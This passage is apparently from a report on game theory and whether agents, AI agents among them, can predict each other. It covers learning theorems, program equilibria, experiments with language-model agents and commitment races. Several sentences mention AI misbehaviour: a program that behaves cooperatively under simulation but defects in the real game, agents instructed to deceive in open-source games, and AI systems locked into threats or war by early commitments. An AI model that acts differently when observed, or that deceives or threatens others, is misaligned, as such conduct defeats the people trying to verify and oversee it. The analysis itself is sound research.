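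where each item stands for its value to her. The difference between winning the coke and buying the cone would have to matter to her exactly 873/127 times as much as the difference between winning the chips and buying the milkshake. This ratio is about 6.874, and if hers is 6.88, she should show tails for certain.

Foster and Young argue that the chance of exact indifference is zero. B's forecast depends on her initial beliefs and on what she has seen. After ten days there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, or just over a million. Whatever method she uses, she can therefore make at most about a million different forecasts on day 11, and only one ratio would make her indifferent for each forecast. If her tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability that they exactly match any of these ratios is zero. The same is true on every other day, so on every day at least one player is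 making a bad forecast. James Jordan first used this kind of argument in 1993, for players who care only about the present round.

The argument requires that B's forecast of A not depend on B's own tastes. Foster and Young justify this by assuming that the two players' tastes are random and independent, so B learns nothing about A from her own liking for coke.

### Foster and Young's theorem

Patient players are harder to deal with, because they might find some predictable pattern that suits them both over time. To cover them, Foster and Young need a definition of successful learning that allows for occasional mistakes. Let pₜ be the probability of heads that a player forecasts for the opponent in round t, and let qₜ be the probability with which the opponent actually intends to show heads. The player learns to predict if, with probability one,

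[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p_T − q_T)²] / T → 0 as T → ∞.

A player who is wrong by 0.5 only in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on still learns to predict by this definition. A player who is wrong by 0.5 in every tenth round does not, because the average squared error approaches 0.025 instead of zero. The players need to forecast only the probabilities of each other's actions, so if one player chooses by flipping a fair coin, a forecast of 50% is exactly right.

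The theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions in which one player's gain is the other's loss and, in every equilibrium, both players use each of their actions with positive probability. Before play begins, a small random amount is added to each payoff, drawn independently from a continuous range. Each player sees only their own payoffs, but both know how the random amounts are drawn. The players are perfectly rational, may discount the future at any positive rate, and learn about each other only from observed actions. Foster and Young proved that if the random amounts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other. Play also never settles close to a Nash equilibrium.

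The proof for matching pennies starts by assuming that both players learn to predict each other. Either player can guarantee an average payoff near zero by tossing a fair coin. Because gains and losses nearly cancel and both forecasts are nearly right, neither player can expect much more than zero. So neither can be close to certain to show heads in the next round, or the other would foresee it and take advantage. Both must therefore randomize, and by the same reasoning they must keep doing so for any number m of further rounds.

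A player who randomizes in m successive rounds must be indifferent between always showing heads and always showing tails in those rounds. If m is large, even a slight increase in the payoffs from heads makes heads the better choice. Given the other payoffs, only one value of a payoff can leave the player indifferent, and the probability of drawing that value at random is zero.

The theorem holds for all learning rules, including the best one. Jordan had shown that players who draw exactly the right conclusions from the history will eventually make forecasts that form an equilibrium. But those forecasts are right only on average over all the opponents who could have produced the same history, while the actual opponent has particular tastes and, in most rounds, intends a particular action. Players in these games also cannot all have a grain of truth, because Kalai and Lehrer's theorem would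 then guarantee that they learn to predict each other.

Foster and Young extend the result to any finite game with normally distributed random errors added to its payoffs. They show that there is always a positive probability that some player never learns to predict the others, though this probability may be extremely small. Normally distributed errors have no upper limit, so they can occasionally turn any game into something like matching pennies. But in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, defecting yields 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the chance of reversing even one of these comparisons would be about one in a trillion.

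The assumptions also exclude several cases. If the prize is a dollar and both players value money in the same known way, they can work out the equilibrium and predict each other's probabilities from the start. Agents that can read each other's code can learn from more than observed actions. The proof also requires perfectly rational players, because a player who randomized when two choices were merely close in value would not have to be exactly indifferent between them.

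### Programs that can ask about themselves

A program could try to predict another program by running it, but if two programs each run the other, neither will ever finish. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) adds that a general procedure for predicting programs would lead to a version of the liar's paradox. Anyone could use such a procedure to write a program that outputs 0 if it is going to output 1, and outputs 1 otherwise.

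The paper's solution is a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can query. A program can query whether some program, possibly itself, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer correctly if the probability is above or below p, but may answer at random if it is exactly p.

A program can query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong because the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, it would be wrong because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. Randomization thus removes the paradox, much as it gives matching pennies an equilibrium.

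Leike and colleagues used such an oracle to build a list of strategies that contains its own best responses. The list consists of every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including those that ordinary programs can compute. Suppose an agent has beliefs over this list and calculates that heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a small program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than one half. The answer is yes, so the agent chooses heads.

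The agent needs the oracle to compare the two values because an ordinary program that calculated both ever more precisely could never establish that they were equal. When they are equal, the small program outputs 1 with probability one half, the oracle answers at random, and either choice is optimal. A program with the oracle can therefore always carry out the agent's best response, so that response is already on the other agents' lists.

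Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the 2016 paper had not fully proved that this list solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supplied a proof. If the players know the repeated game they are in, share one oracle and give some weight to every strategy on the list, they will eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, including in matching pennies.

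This result is compatible with Foster and Young's, despite seeming to contradict it, because the two make different assumptions about payoffs. Foster and Young draw payoffs at random from a continuous range, while Wyeth and colleagues assume that a program can compute them. Programs can compute only countably many numbers, so a random draw from a continuous range almost never lands on one of them. The games in which the oracle works therefore belong to the negligible set of exceptions that Foster and Young's theorem allows. This set matters for AI agents because any payoff stored in a real computer is computable.

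The oracle itself is much less realistic. No program can compute one exactly. Leike and colleagues showed that a program can produce a series of provisional answers that approach those of a reflective oracle, but the program can never determine how close they are. The agents also have to share the same oracle, which in effect settles in advance which equilibrium they will play. In Chicken, one consistent oracle would have A swerve and B go straight, while another would have the reverse, so agents built by two developers who approximated different oracles could still crash into each other.

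### When the agents do not know the game

If agents have to learn the game as well as each other's strategies, even a grain of truth may not be enough. Leike and colleagues describe two agents playing matching pennies without knowing it. The agent that wins when the coins match repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads, so the first wins two thirds of the rounds. The first agent could win every round by always showing heads, and its opponent could win every round by learning the cycle. But each agent began with a strong belief that any departure from its routine would bring a payoff of zero forever, so neither ever tries anything else and learns that the belief is false.

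Agents can avoid this trap by using Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts for a while as if the hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Sometimes it acts on an unlikely hypothesis and discovers something that an agent with fixed habits would have missed. Leike and colleagues proved that if all the agents use Thompson sampling with a reflective oracle, then in any computable game, known or unknown, the probability that each is within ε of a best response approaches one, but they do not say how many rounds this takes. The agents typically do not learn what the others would do in situations that never arise.

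### Being right only about what happens

Thomas Norman made use of this last limitation in 2022. According to Kang, Norman saw that players need to predict and respond well only along the path that play actually takes, not for every possible history.

Suppose A and B cooperate in every round, and A expects that a single defection would make B retaliate forever, when B would actually forgive after one round. A still predicts every round correctly, because A never defects. Nachbar's contradiction does not apply here, because it came from requiring good responses to histories like the one in which A defects. But if A defects by accident, its forecast of the next round may be badly wrong.

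Norman also identified a class of games, which he called MM*, in which even this weaker kind of learning is impossible. A game is MM* if every player's "foreseen" payoff (this name is not Norman's) is below that player's minimum from the folk theorem. The foreseen payoff is the most a player can get from a single fixed action if the others know what it will be and respond in their own interest, with ties going against the player. The minimum is the lowest payoff that the others can hold the player to.

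| Game | Foreseen payoff | Minimum | MM*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | −1 | 0 | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | No |
| Chicken | 4 | 1 | No |

In matching pennies, a player whose choice the other can foresee always loses, but one who tosses a coin breaks even. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver gets the best possible result if the other expects them to go straight. In an MM* game, being predictable is worse for every player than the worst the others could otherwise do to them.

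Anyone who knows the payoffs can make this comparison before the agents meet. It is useful mainly as a warning, because learning can still lead to different equilibria in games outside the class. Two drivers in Chicken may learn to predict each other perfectly, but which one ends up swerving every time may depend on their initial beliefs.

### Language models that sample from their beliefs

Kang applies Norman's approach to AI agents built on large language models. These models generate output by random sampling, and Kang cites experiments in which they do not reliably choose the option with the highest expected payoff. Kang therefore replaces exact best responses with a rule close to Thompson sampling. The agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and plays the best response to that hypothesis.

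If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the expected loss from using a single sample is at most the probability that two independent samples differ. If an agent assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to its only two hypotheses, its expected loss is at most 0.18 (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²). With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the limit is about 0.02. The loss approaches zero as the agent becomes certain which hypothesis describes its opponent, and is zero if the same response is best under all the remaining hypotheses.

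Kang proves that with probability one, agents using this rule eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. The proof assumes that the game is not MM*, that each agent has a finite list of possible opponent strategies, and that the list contains the true one. The evidence must also eventually rule out every listed strategy that calls for a different response than the true one does. A similar theorem covers agents that must learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

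A simpler rule is to predict only the opponent's next move and respond to that. Kang proves that under a grain of truth, agents using this rule reach an equilibrium of the single round, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither agent randomizes in this equilibrium, because the rule always gives a definite choice. Matching pennies has no equilibrium of this kind, so two agents using the rule there cannot both have a grain of truth.

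Kang tested these ideas on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, by having two copies play each other. One version of the agent chose its action directly, with its usual reasoning switched off. Another predicted the opponent's next move before acting. The third sampled a hypothesis about the opponent's strategy and planned ahead. Kang ran each version 20 times on each game. Each run lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after every round, and Kang scored rounds 190 to 200.

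The five games were the prisoner's dilemma and four others:

- In the battle of the sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which.
- In a promotion game, two firms choose between regular prices, discounts and a price war.
- In the Samaritan game, a helper supports someone who may stop making an effort.
- In the lemons game, a buyer has to trust a seller who may supply poor quality.

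When Kang counted any equilibrium action as a success, all three versions scored 100 percent in every game, except that the agent choosing directly scored zero in the lemons game. This test is lenient because it counts both mutual cooperation and mutual defection as successes in the prisoner's dilemma, so a perfect score there means only that the two copies made the same choice.

In a stricter test, Kang described one cooperative strategy for each game in the prompt and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the strategy was to cooperate, respond to exploitation with three rounds of defection, and then cooperate again. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which both copies followed the strategy. The first figure in each cell is for agents that knew the payoffs, and the second is for agents that had to learn them from noisy observations.

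| Game | Chooses directly | Predicts next move | Samples and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 78.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 / 0 | 0 / 15.0 | 99.5 / 72.7 |
| Promotion | 0 / 0 | 0 / 3.6 | 100 / 75.9 |
| Samaritan | 0 / 5.0 | 0 / 4.5 | 99.5 / 79.1 |
| Lemons | 0 / 10.0 | 0 / 5.0 | 100 / 75.0 |

The differences are large, but they are weak evidence that language models learn to predict each other. The agents got their expectations from the prompt, so Kang presents this as a test of whether they can carry out a cooperative plan once they hold favourable beliefs. The version that did well also had a separate planning procedure. After the model named a likely strategy for the opponent, this procedure simulated several possible replies and chose the one with the highest payoff. The other versions had no such procedure, so part of the gap may come from the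 planner rather than from the model's understanding of its opponent.

The theorem assumes that the list contains the opponent's true strategy, an assumption that is harder to satisfy than it looks. Kang's experiments used a short list of strategies that never randomize. An opponent that samples its own plans at random does not strictly follow any of these, unless all its samples happen to lead to the same actions. The assumption therefore avoids much of the problem that Nachbar raised.

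The experiments also did not include the games where theory predicts the most trouble, since all five games tested have an equilibrium in which no player randomizes. Each agent played a copy of itself, so both sides had the same model, instructions and list of strategies. An agent from another developer might well follow a strategy that isn't on the list, and the convergence theorem would then not apply.

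## What changes when agents can read each other's code or are copies?

The players in the previous section's theorems could learn about each other only by watching each other act. With AI agents, a developer can also publish an agent's code, and an opponent can read or run it before making a move. Hadfield and Koh list this as one way AI agents may differ strategically from people. Two agents may also be copies of one program, so that each already has the other's code.

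### Why running the opponent is not enough

Suppose A and B are programs that play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each receives the other's code. A could run B's code to see whether B cooperates, then copy B's move. If B did the same, neither program would ever finish, as the previous section noted. But the plan works if only one program uses it, as the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained to Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety. If A's developer publishes A first, B's developer does best to reply with a program that cooperates.

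A cleverer program might analyse B's code without running it, but no program can do this correctly for every possible opponent, because of the liar's paradox from the previous section. Someone could always write an opponent that runs the forecasting program on its own code and then does the opposite of the forecast. Logicians call this a diagonal argument. Rice's theorem extends the result to any question about what a program computes. Unless the answer is the same for every program, no program can answer the question correctly for all of them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) both cite the theorem as an obstacle.

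This does not make any particular program unpredictable. Anyone can predict that a program whose only instruction is "cooperate" will cooperate. A time limit also removes the paradox. If every program must choose its move within a million steps, an observer with a computer that can run more steps than that can predict both programs by running them. The programs may still be unable to predict each other this way, because simulating an opponent that uses all million steps would leave a player no steps for its own decision.

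### Programs that cooperate in a single round

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code and then acts for the player. He defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, meaning that neither player can do better by submitting a different one. His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the opponent's code is textually identical to its own and defects otherwise.

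With the payoffs from the first section, two players who submit this program get 2 each. A player who switched to any other program would face defection and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This makes mutual cooperation stable in a single round, which is impossible when players choose their actions directly. The program also avoids the endless loop because it compares two texts, which always finishes, instead of predicting its opponent's action.

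This program's weakness is that it defects if the two programs' texts differ at all. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of an added comment, which ends cooperation even though it has no effect on what a program does. Two developers therefore have to agree on the exact text in advance. A program that checks for only part of the text can be deceived. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winner contained such words and defected anyway.

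*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Its program FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's move depends on a proof about the other's move. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

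Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would then cooperate, so P would be true. This reasoning is a proof that if P is provable, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Comments and spacing make no difference to FairBot, because they don't affect what one can prove about a program. If FairBot's rules of proof are sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A search through all possible proofs might never end, but Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem still holds for programs that check only proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs cooperate if both limits are high enough, even if the limits differ. Neural networks are a more serious difficulty, because, as Cooper and colleagues note, it may be hard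 or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large one.

The same logic can also lead to defection. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and cooperates otherwise. Two copies of this program will both defect, by the same argument that makes two FairBots cooperate. In each case, each program correctly predicts the other's action and takes the same action. Whether they cooperate depends on whether their developers wrote them to search for a proof of cooperation or a proof of defection.

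Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, made the original idea of running the opponent work by adding a little randomness. With a small probability e, his program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies that program's move. If both players submit this program with e = 0.05, every run has a 5 percent chance of ending the chain of simulations. The chain averages 20 runs (1/0.05), counting the first, and has about a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding 100. The last run always cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so both players are certain to cooperate.

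If the opponent instead submits a different program, which cooperates with probability p, Oesterheld's program will cooperate with probability 0.05 + 0.95p, and the opponent's average payoff will be 1.1 + 0.9p. The opponent therefore does best by always cooperating, for a payoff of 2. A program that always defects gets 1.1, slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Lowering e to 0.01 reduces the defector's payoff to 1.02, but the chain of simulations then averages 100 runs.

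This program has to be able to run its opponent but doesn't have to analyze how it works, so the opponent could be a neural network. The program relies on the opponent behaving the same way in a simulation as in the real game. An opponent that could tell the difference could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

A third player causes another problem, because each run would then have to simulate two opponents with probability 0.95. Each run would trigger an average of 1.9 more, so the number of simulations would grow exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which lets them stop at the same depth. They also proved that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot support every outcome that programs like Tennenholtz's can.

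Developers who never communicate might choose different methods, and Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, asks whether the resulting programs would cooperate. In one encouraging case he described to Filan, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the opponent to cooperate meets Oesterheld's simulator. The proof is easy because the simulator either cooperates outright or copies the opponent's simulated move, so both programs cooperate. Tennenholtz's program would defect against either.

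### More stable outcomes, fewer firm forecasts

When players choose their actions directly, an observer of a single prisoner's dilemma can predict mutual defection from the payoff table. That prediction is no longer reliable if the players instead submit programs that can read each other. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since two programs that always defect are best responses to each other, but mutual cooperation and many outcomes in between are now equilibria too.

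Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem that describes all of them. A pair of average payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if the players could produce it by choosing their actions independently (possibly at random) and each player gets at least the payoff the other could hold them to. For example, A might always cooperate while B cooperates only 60 percent of the time. A then averages 1.2 and B averages 2.4. A's developer has reason to accept this if B's program will defect against any program except the one that always cooperates on these terms, because any other program would get A at most 1. In other equilibria, A's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2.5, the same range as when the game repeats indefinitely.

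Transparency thus makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. In matching pennies, it doesn't change the equilibrium payoffs. Each player can guarantee an average of zero, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so every program equilibrium gives both players an average of zero. Oesterheld gives a similar reason for the secrecy of trading algorithms: trading is roughly zero-sum, so firms have little to gain from showing rivals how their programs work.

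Once two developers have submitted their programs, anyone with both texts can usually find out what will happen by running them. Forecasting which programs the developers will submit is harder. Suppose two developers have to divide $100, and each submits a program that insists on $60. Even if each program could read the other's code perfectly, the bargain would fail, because each developer committed to a demand without knowing the other's.

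### Revealing private information on conditions

As the second section described, private information can lead to wars and lost sales even when both sides could gain from an agreement. Agents can often solve this problem if they can prove what they know. If strong armies can prove their strength, they will, and everyone will take a refusal as a sign of weakness. The strongest of the remaining armies then have a reason to prove theirs, and so on until nearly all have done so.

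*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (Di Giovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a case where this reasoning fails. One country offers to divide a territory with another, whose army may be weak or strong. The second country can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also discover which of two places is its weak point. The first country would attack the weak point if it knew the location, but wouldn't risk a guess. A strong second country may therefore refuse the inspectors, receive an offer suited to a weak one, and go to war.

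Di Giovanni and Clifton propose that each side use a device that reveals its owner's information and carries out an agreed settlement if the other side's device will do the same. Otherwise, the device reveals nothing to the other side and punishes it. The strong country can now admit the inspectors safely, because it does so only if the first country has bound itself not to attack the weak point.

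They prove a folk theorem for these devices. An outcome is an equilibrium if it is feasible and each side, given its own private information, expects to do at least as well as it would under punishment. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the second condition. In the auction from the second section, a buyer with a value of 0.7 and a seller with a cost of 0.5 failed to trade because both misstated these figures. With conditional disclosure, they could reveal the true figures and trade at 0.6. A sale could happen whenever the buyer valued the item more than the seller did, which is half of all cases instead of 28 percent. But a rule that set the price at 0.55 or 0.65 in this case could also be stable, so an observer still couldn't predict how the two would share the gain.

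Di Giovanni and Clifton extend Oesterheld's simulator to show that computer programs could serve as such devices. They point out that, in practice, one side has to show that the code it has shared is the code that will govern its behaviour, and that the shared code may itself give away the private information. They suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what the devices allow. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything else. They say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are as transparent as their framework requires. They also doubt that separately trained neural networks could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated.

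### Copies and near copies

Copies may be able to cooperate without reading any code. In the 1980s, Douglas Hofstadter argued in *Scientific American* for what he called superrationality. Two players who reason in exactly the same way from the same information will make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, they will therefore either both cooperate, which gives each player 2, or both defect, which gives each 1. A player who understands this should cooperate.

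The standard objection is that one player's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting yields a payoff 1 higher than cooperating whatever the other copy does. The two sides disagree about whether a rational player should consider what a choice reveals about the other player, as Hofstadter argues, or only what it causes. An observer who knows that two agents are exact copies, with the same inputs and no randomness, can rule out the two outcomes in which they choose differently. To predict which of the remaining two will occur, the observer also needs to know which kind of reasoning the copies follow.

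Hofstadter's argument works for imperfect copies only if they are very similar. Suppose an agent believes the other will make the same choice as it does with probability s, whichever choice that is. By this reasoning, cooperating yields 2s on average, and defecting yields s + 3(1 − s), or 3 − 2s. Cooperating is better only if s is above three quarters.

Oesterheld observes that it is hard to say how similar two people are, even brothers, whereas running several copies of one program is routine. Even if all sufficiently capable agents settled on the same decision theory, they would not necessarily choose alike, because a decision theory is only a general standard for what makes a choice rational. Agents that share one can still have different decision procedures. A decision procedure includes everything that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice, such as how it describes the problem,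 what evidence it notices and what shortcuts it takes.

Suppose Alice and Bob, the bargainers from the second section, both accept Hofstadter's argument, and each makes the demand that they think all agents like them should make. If Alice calculates this demand from Nash's solution and Bob from Kalai and Smorodinsky's, their demands will still clash. Copies of one language model share far more than a decision theory, but their owners may give them different instructions, and random sampling can lead them to different answers even when their instructions are the same. Experiments are needed to find out how alike copies are in practice.

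Similarity can also be a disadvantage. Two identical copies of a coding agent might each have to choose one of two bugs to fix, without communicating. If they have the same inputs and use no randomness, they will both choose the same bug and leave the other unfixed. Each can predict the other perfectly, but to divide the work they need some difference between them, such as a number assigned to each copy.

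### Language models that write programs for each other

Agents cannot usefully read each other's neural network parameters, which are just long lists of numbers. Lin and colleagues therefore have language models write ordinary programs to play games for them. The model reads an opponent's program, writes one to play against it, and revises its program using game scores and tests of whether the code runs. The model may misread the code, so this method lacks the certainty of a proof. Lin and colleagues report success in several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. These cases are favourable because the players mainly need to find a joint plan rather than protect themselves from each other.

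Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They asked 12 models whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To make sure the models weren't relying on informative names, they repeated the test with the strategy names removed, and again with nearly every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string.

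The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, predicted correctly about 88 percent of the time on the original programs and 84 percent when nearly all the names in the code were meaningless. Models did much better when asked to reason step by step, with Mistral Small's accuracy on the original programs rising from 40 to 80 percent. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably do better. But the test leaves out the circular part of the problem, because the opponent was fixed and never read the program it was playing against.

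In their second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents built on the open model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At every stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The two new programs then played a game in which they could read each other's current code. The two games tested were a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and earn a point for every coin they pick up. A player loses two points whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

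Every agent had the goal of maximizing its score, but some also had instructions to do so cooperatively and without deception, while others had instructions to deceive whenever it helped. Agents of all types generally did best against a cooperative opponent. The cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to the other types, and the deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents.

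The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, but the agents kept responding to each other. GPT-4o classified only 9.9 percent of the programs from later stages as showing no reaction to the opponent's previous program. The agents did more of their adapting between games, when they wrote new programs, and their programs relied more on the history of play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which doesn't require reading code. The experiment therefore does not test whether language models would find a way to cooperate in a single round, where there is no history to respond to.

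Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximized their scores took over from any starting mix of the three types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents and a population of only deceptive agents were both stable. A forecaster who knew all the average scores could therefore predict the final population in the Coin Game, but would also need to know the starting mix in the prisoner's dilemma.

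## How does the power to make binding commitments affect prediction?

A commitment is a binding restriction on one's own later choices, and it is credible if others have reason to believe it. For example, a developer makes a commitment by submitting a program that always demands $60 out of $100 and that can't be changed afterwards. A credible commitment makes an agent easier to predict, which is usually the reason for making one. But when both sides can commit, the outcome may become harder to predict.

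### Gaining by giving up options

*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) starts from the fact that bargaining often has no logical stopping point. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. Whichever of these prices one side insists on, the other knows that side would accept a worse one rather than lose the sale. The buyer should concede only if the seller won't, and the seller is reasoning the same way about the buyer.

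In Schelling's solution, the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet, she must take $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has improved his bargain by making some of his options worse. An observer who knows about the bet can also predict the price, which could otherwise have been anything from $16,000 to $20,000.

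The bet works only if it is hard to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell for $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would collect nothing. Schelling describes several other commitments that are harder to undo. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour can persuade their members to expect $2, so that the leaders would lose their positions if they settled for less. A government can send negotiators bound by a law that the legislature has no time to change. A company can send an agent with instructions the agent can't change. An AI agent with a fixed minimum price resembles this last case, if the other side can verify the instruction and believes the owner won't step in.

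Schelling notes that even the parties are often unsure how strong a commitment is. An outside observer can rarely tell whether someone is using commitment as a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident.

Schelling sets these practical problems aside by imagining a culture in which adding "cross my heart" to an offer makes it absolutely binding. If the two sides know each other's limits, whoever makes the first such offer wins, because the other can only accept it or lose the deal. Suppose instead that they bargain by post, and an offer becomes binding when its author signs it. While the buyer's letter offering $16,000 is on its way, the seller may sign one insisting on $19,000. Neither can back down, so there is no sale. Someone known to be unable to receive letters has an advantage, because no letter can deter them from committing.

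### Commitment in Chicken

The game of Chicken from the first section shows what happens when both sides have this power. Suppose each driver can commit to going straight by throwing out the steering wheel before the race, and that a driver who still has a wheel always swerves. If only one driver commits, that driver gets 4 and the other gets 1. If neither commits, both get 3, and if both commit, they crash and get 0.

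Suppose A thinks that B will commit with probability q. A's average payoff is 4(1 − q) = 4 − 4q from committing and q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − 2q from waiting, so committing is better whenever q is below one half. If each driver thinks the other has a 30 percent chance of committing, each expects 2.8 from committing and 2.4 from waiting. Both throw out their wheels and crash, although each made the best choice given what they believed.

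These are the payoffs of the original game, with "commit" in place of "go straight" and "wait" in place of "swerve". The power to commit has only moved the problem of prediction to an earlier stage. An observer who sees one driver throw out a wheel while the other still has one can predict the result of the race with confidence. Before that moment, the observer needs to know what each driver believes about the other:

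| | B thinks A commits 30% of the time | B thinks A commits 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **A thinks B commits 30% of the time** | Both commit: 0, 0 | Only A commits: 4, 1 |
| **A thinks B commits 70% of the time** | Only B commits: 1, 4 | Neither commits: 3, 3 |

As in the original game, only the two outcomes in which a single driver commits are equilibria.

Unreliable commitments can make the outcome easier to predict. Suppose that an attempt to jam the steering works only 40 percent of the time, and that a driver whose attempt fails swerves. If the other driver is also trying, a driver averages 2.28 by trying and 2.2 by not trying. If the other driver isn't trying, the averages are 3.4 and 3. Trying is therefore the better choice regardless of what the other driver does. An observer can predict that both will try and that 16 percent of their meetings (0.4 × 0.4) will end in a crash,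 even though both drivers would prefer that neither tried. The same reasoning holds for any success rate below one half. Above that, each driver's best choice again depends on what the other does.

Agents may also be able to break their commitments, but at a penalty. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* models bargainers who incur a penalty for conceding, and the strength of their commitments depends on what they demand. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once. As the penalty becomes very high, the model predicts a single outcome, in which the two sides' gains are in a fixed proportion. Ehud Kalai proposed this solution separately from his work with Smorodinsky. So bargaining with commitments sometimes has a determinate outcome, but this prediction applies to players who are in equilibrium, and other theories predict different outcomes.

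### The race to commit first

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that the advantage of committing first could lead AI systems into disaster. The argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will give in to a credible threat if it expects resisting to turn out worse, and it will threaten others if it expects them to give in. The agent that commits first can therefore largely dictate what the other does.

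Committing first means committing before learning what the other agent has committed to, which need not be earlier in time. Suppose A and B can each predict the other by reasoning carefully. If A thinks long enough to work out that B will go straight, A's best response is to swerve. A would have done better by committing to go straight before thinking about B, as long as B then discovered the commitment and swerved. Although predicting the opponent guarantees a win in matching pennies, it may force an agent to give way in Chicken.

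This pushes both agents to commit when they know least about each other. Kokotajlo accepts that they will weigh committing early against the benefits of learning and thinking more, but claims that the race makes them commit sooner than would be best for them collectively. For example, two AI systems might each commit, perhaps as a defence, to punishing anyone who bullies them. If one counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, they could meet years later and find that they have committed themselves to war.

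One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, so they might be rare among AI systems too. Kokotajlo replies that drastic commitments are much easier for software, which only needs a change to its code, and that others may find them easier to believe. Victims may also find it harder to retaliate against an AI system than against a person, and concern for reputation may restrain it less. The point about belief is the weakest of these for current systems, because it is hard to prove anything about what a large neural network will do, as the previous section described. An agent gains nothing by racing to make a commitment that nobody can verify. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is big and does not claim that disaster is the default outcome.

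### Refusing just often enough

In the comments on Kokotajlo's post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that only foolish agents would give in to whoever commits first. He used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or refuses, leaving both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer demands $6. Yudkowsky would have the responder accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. Demanding $6 then earns the proposer slightly less than $5 on average, which is worse than asking for $5.

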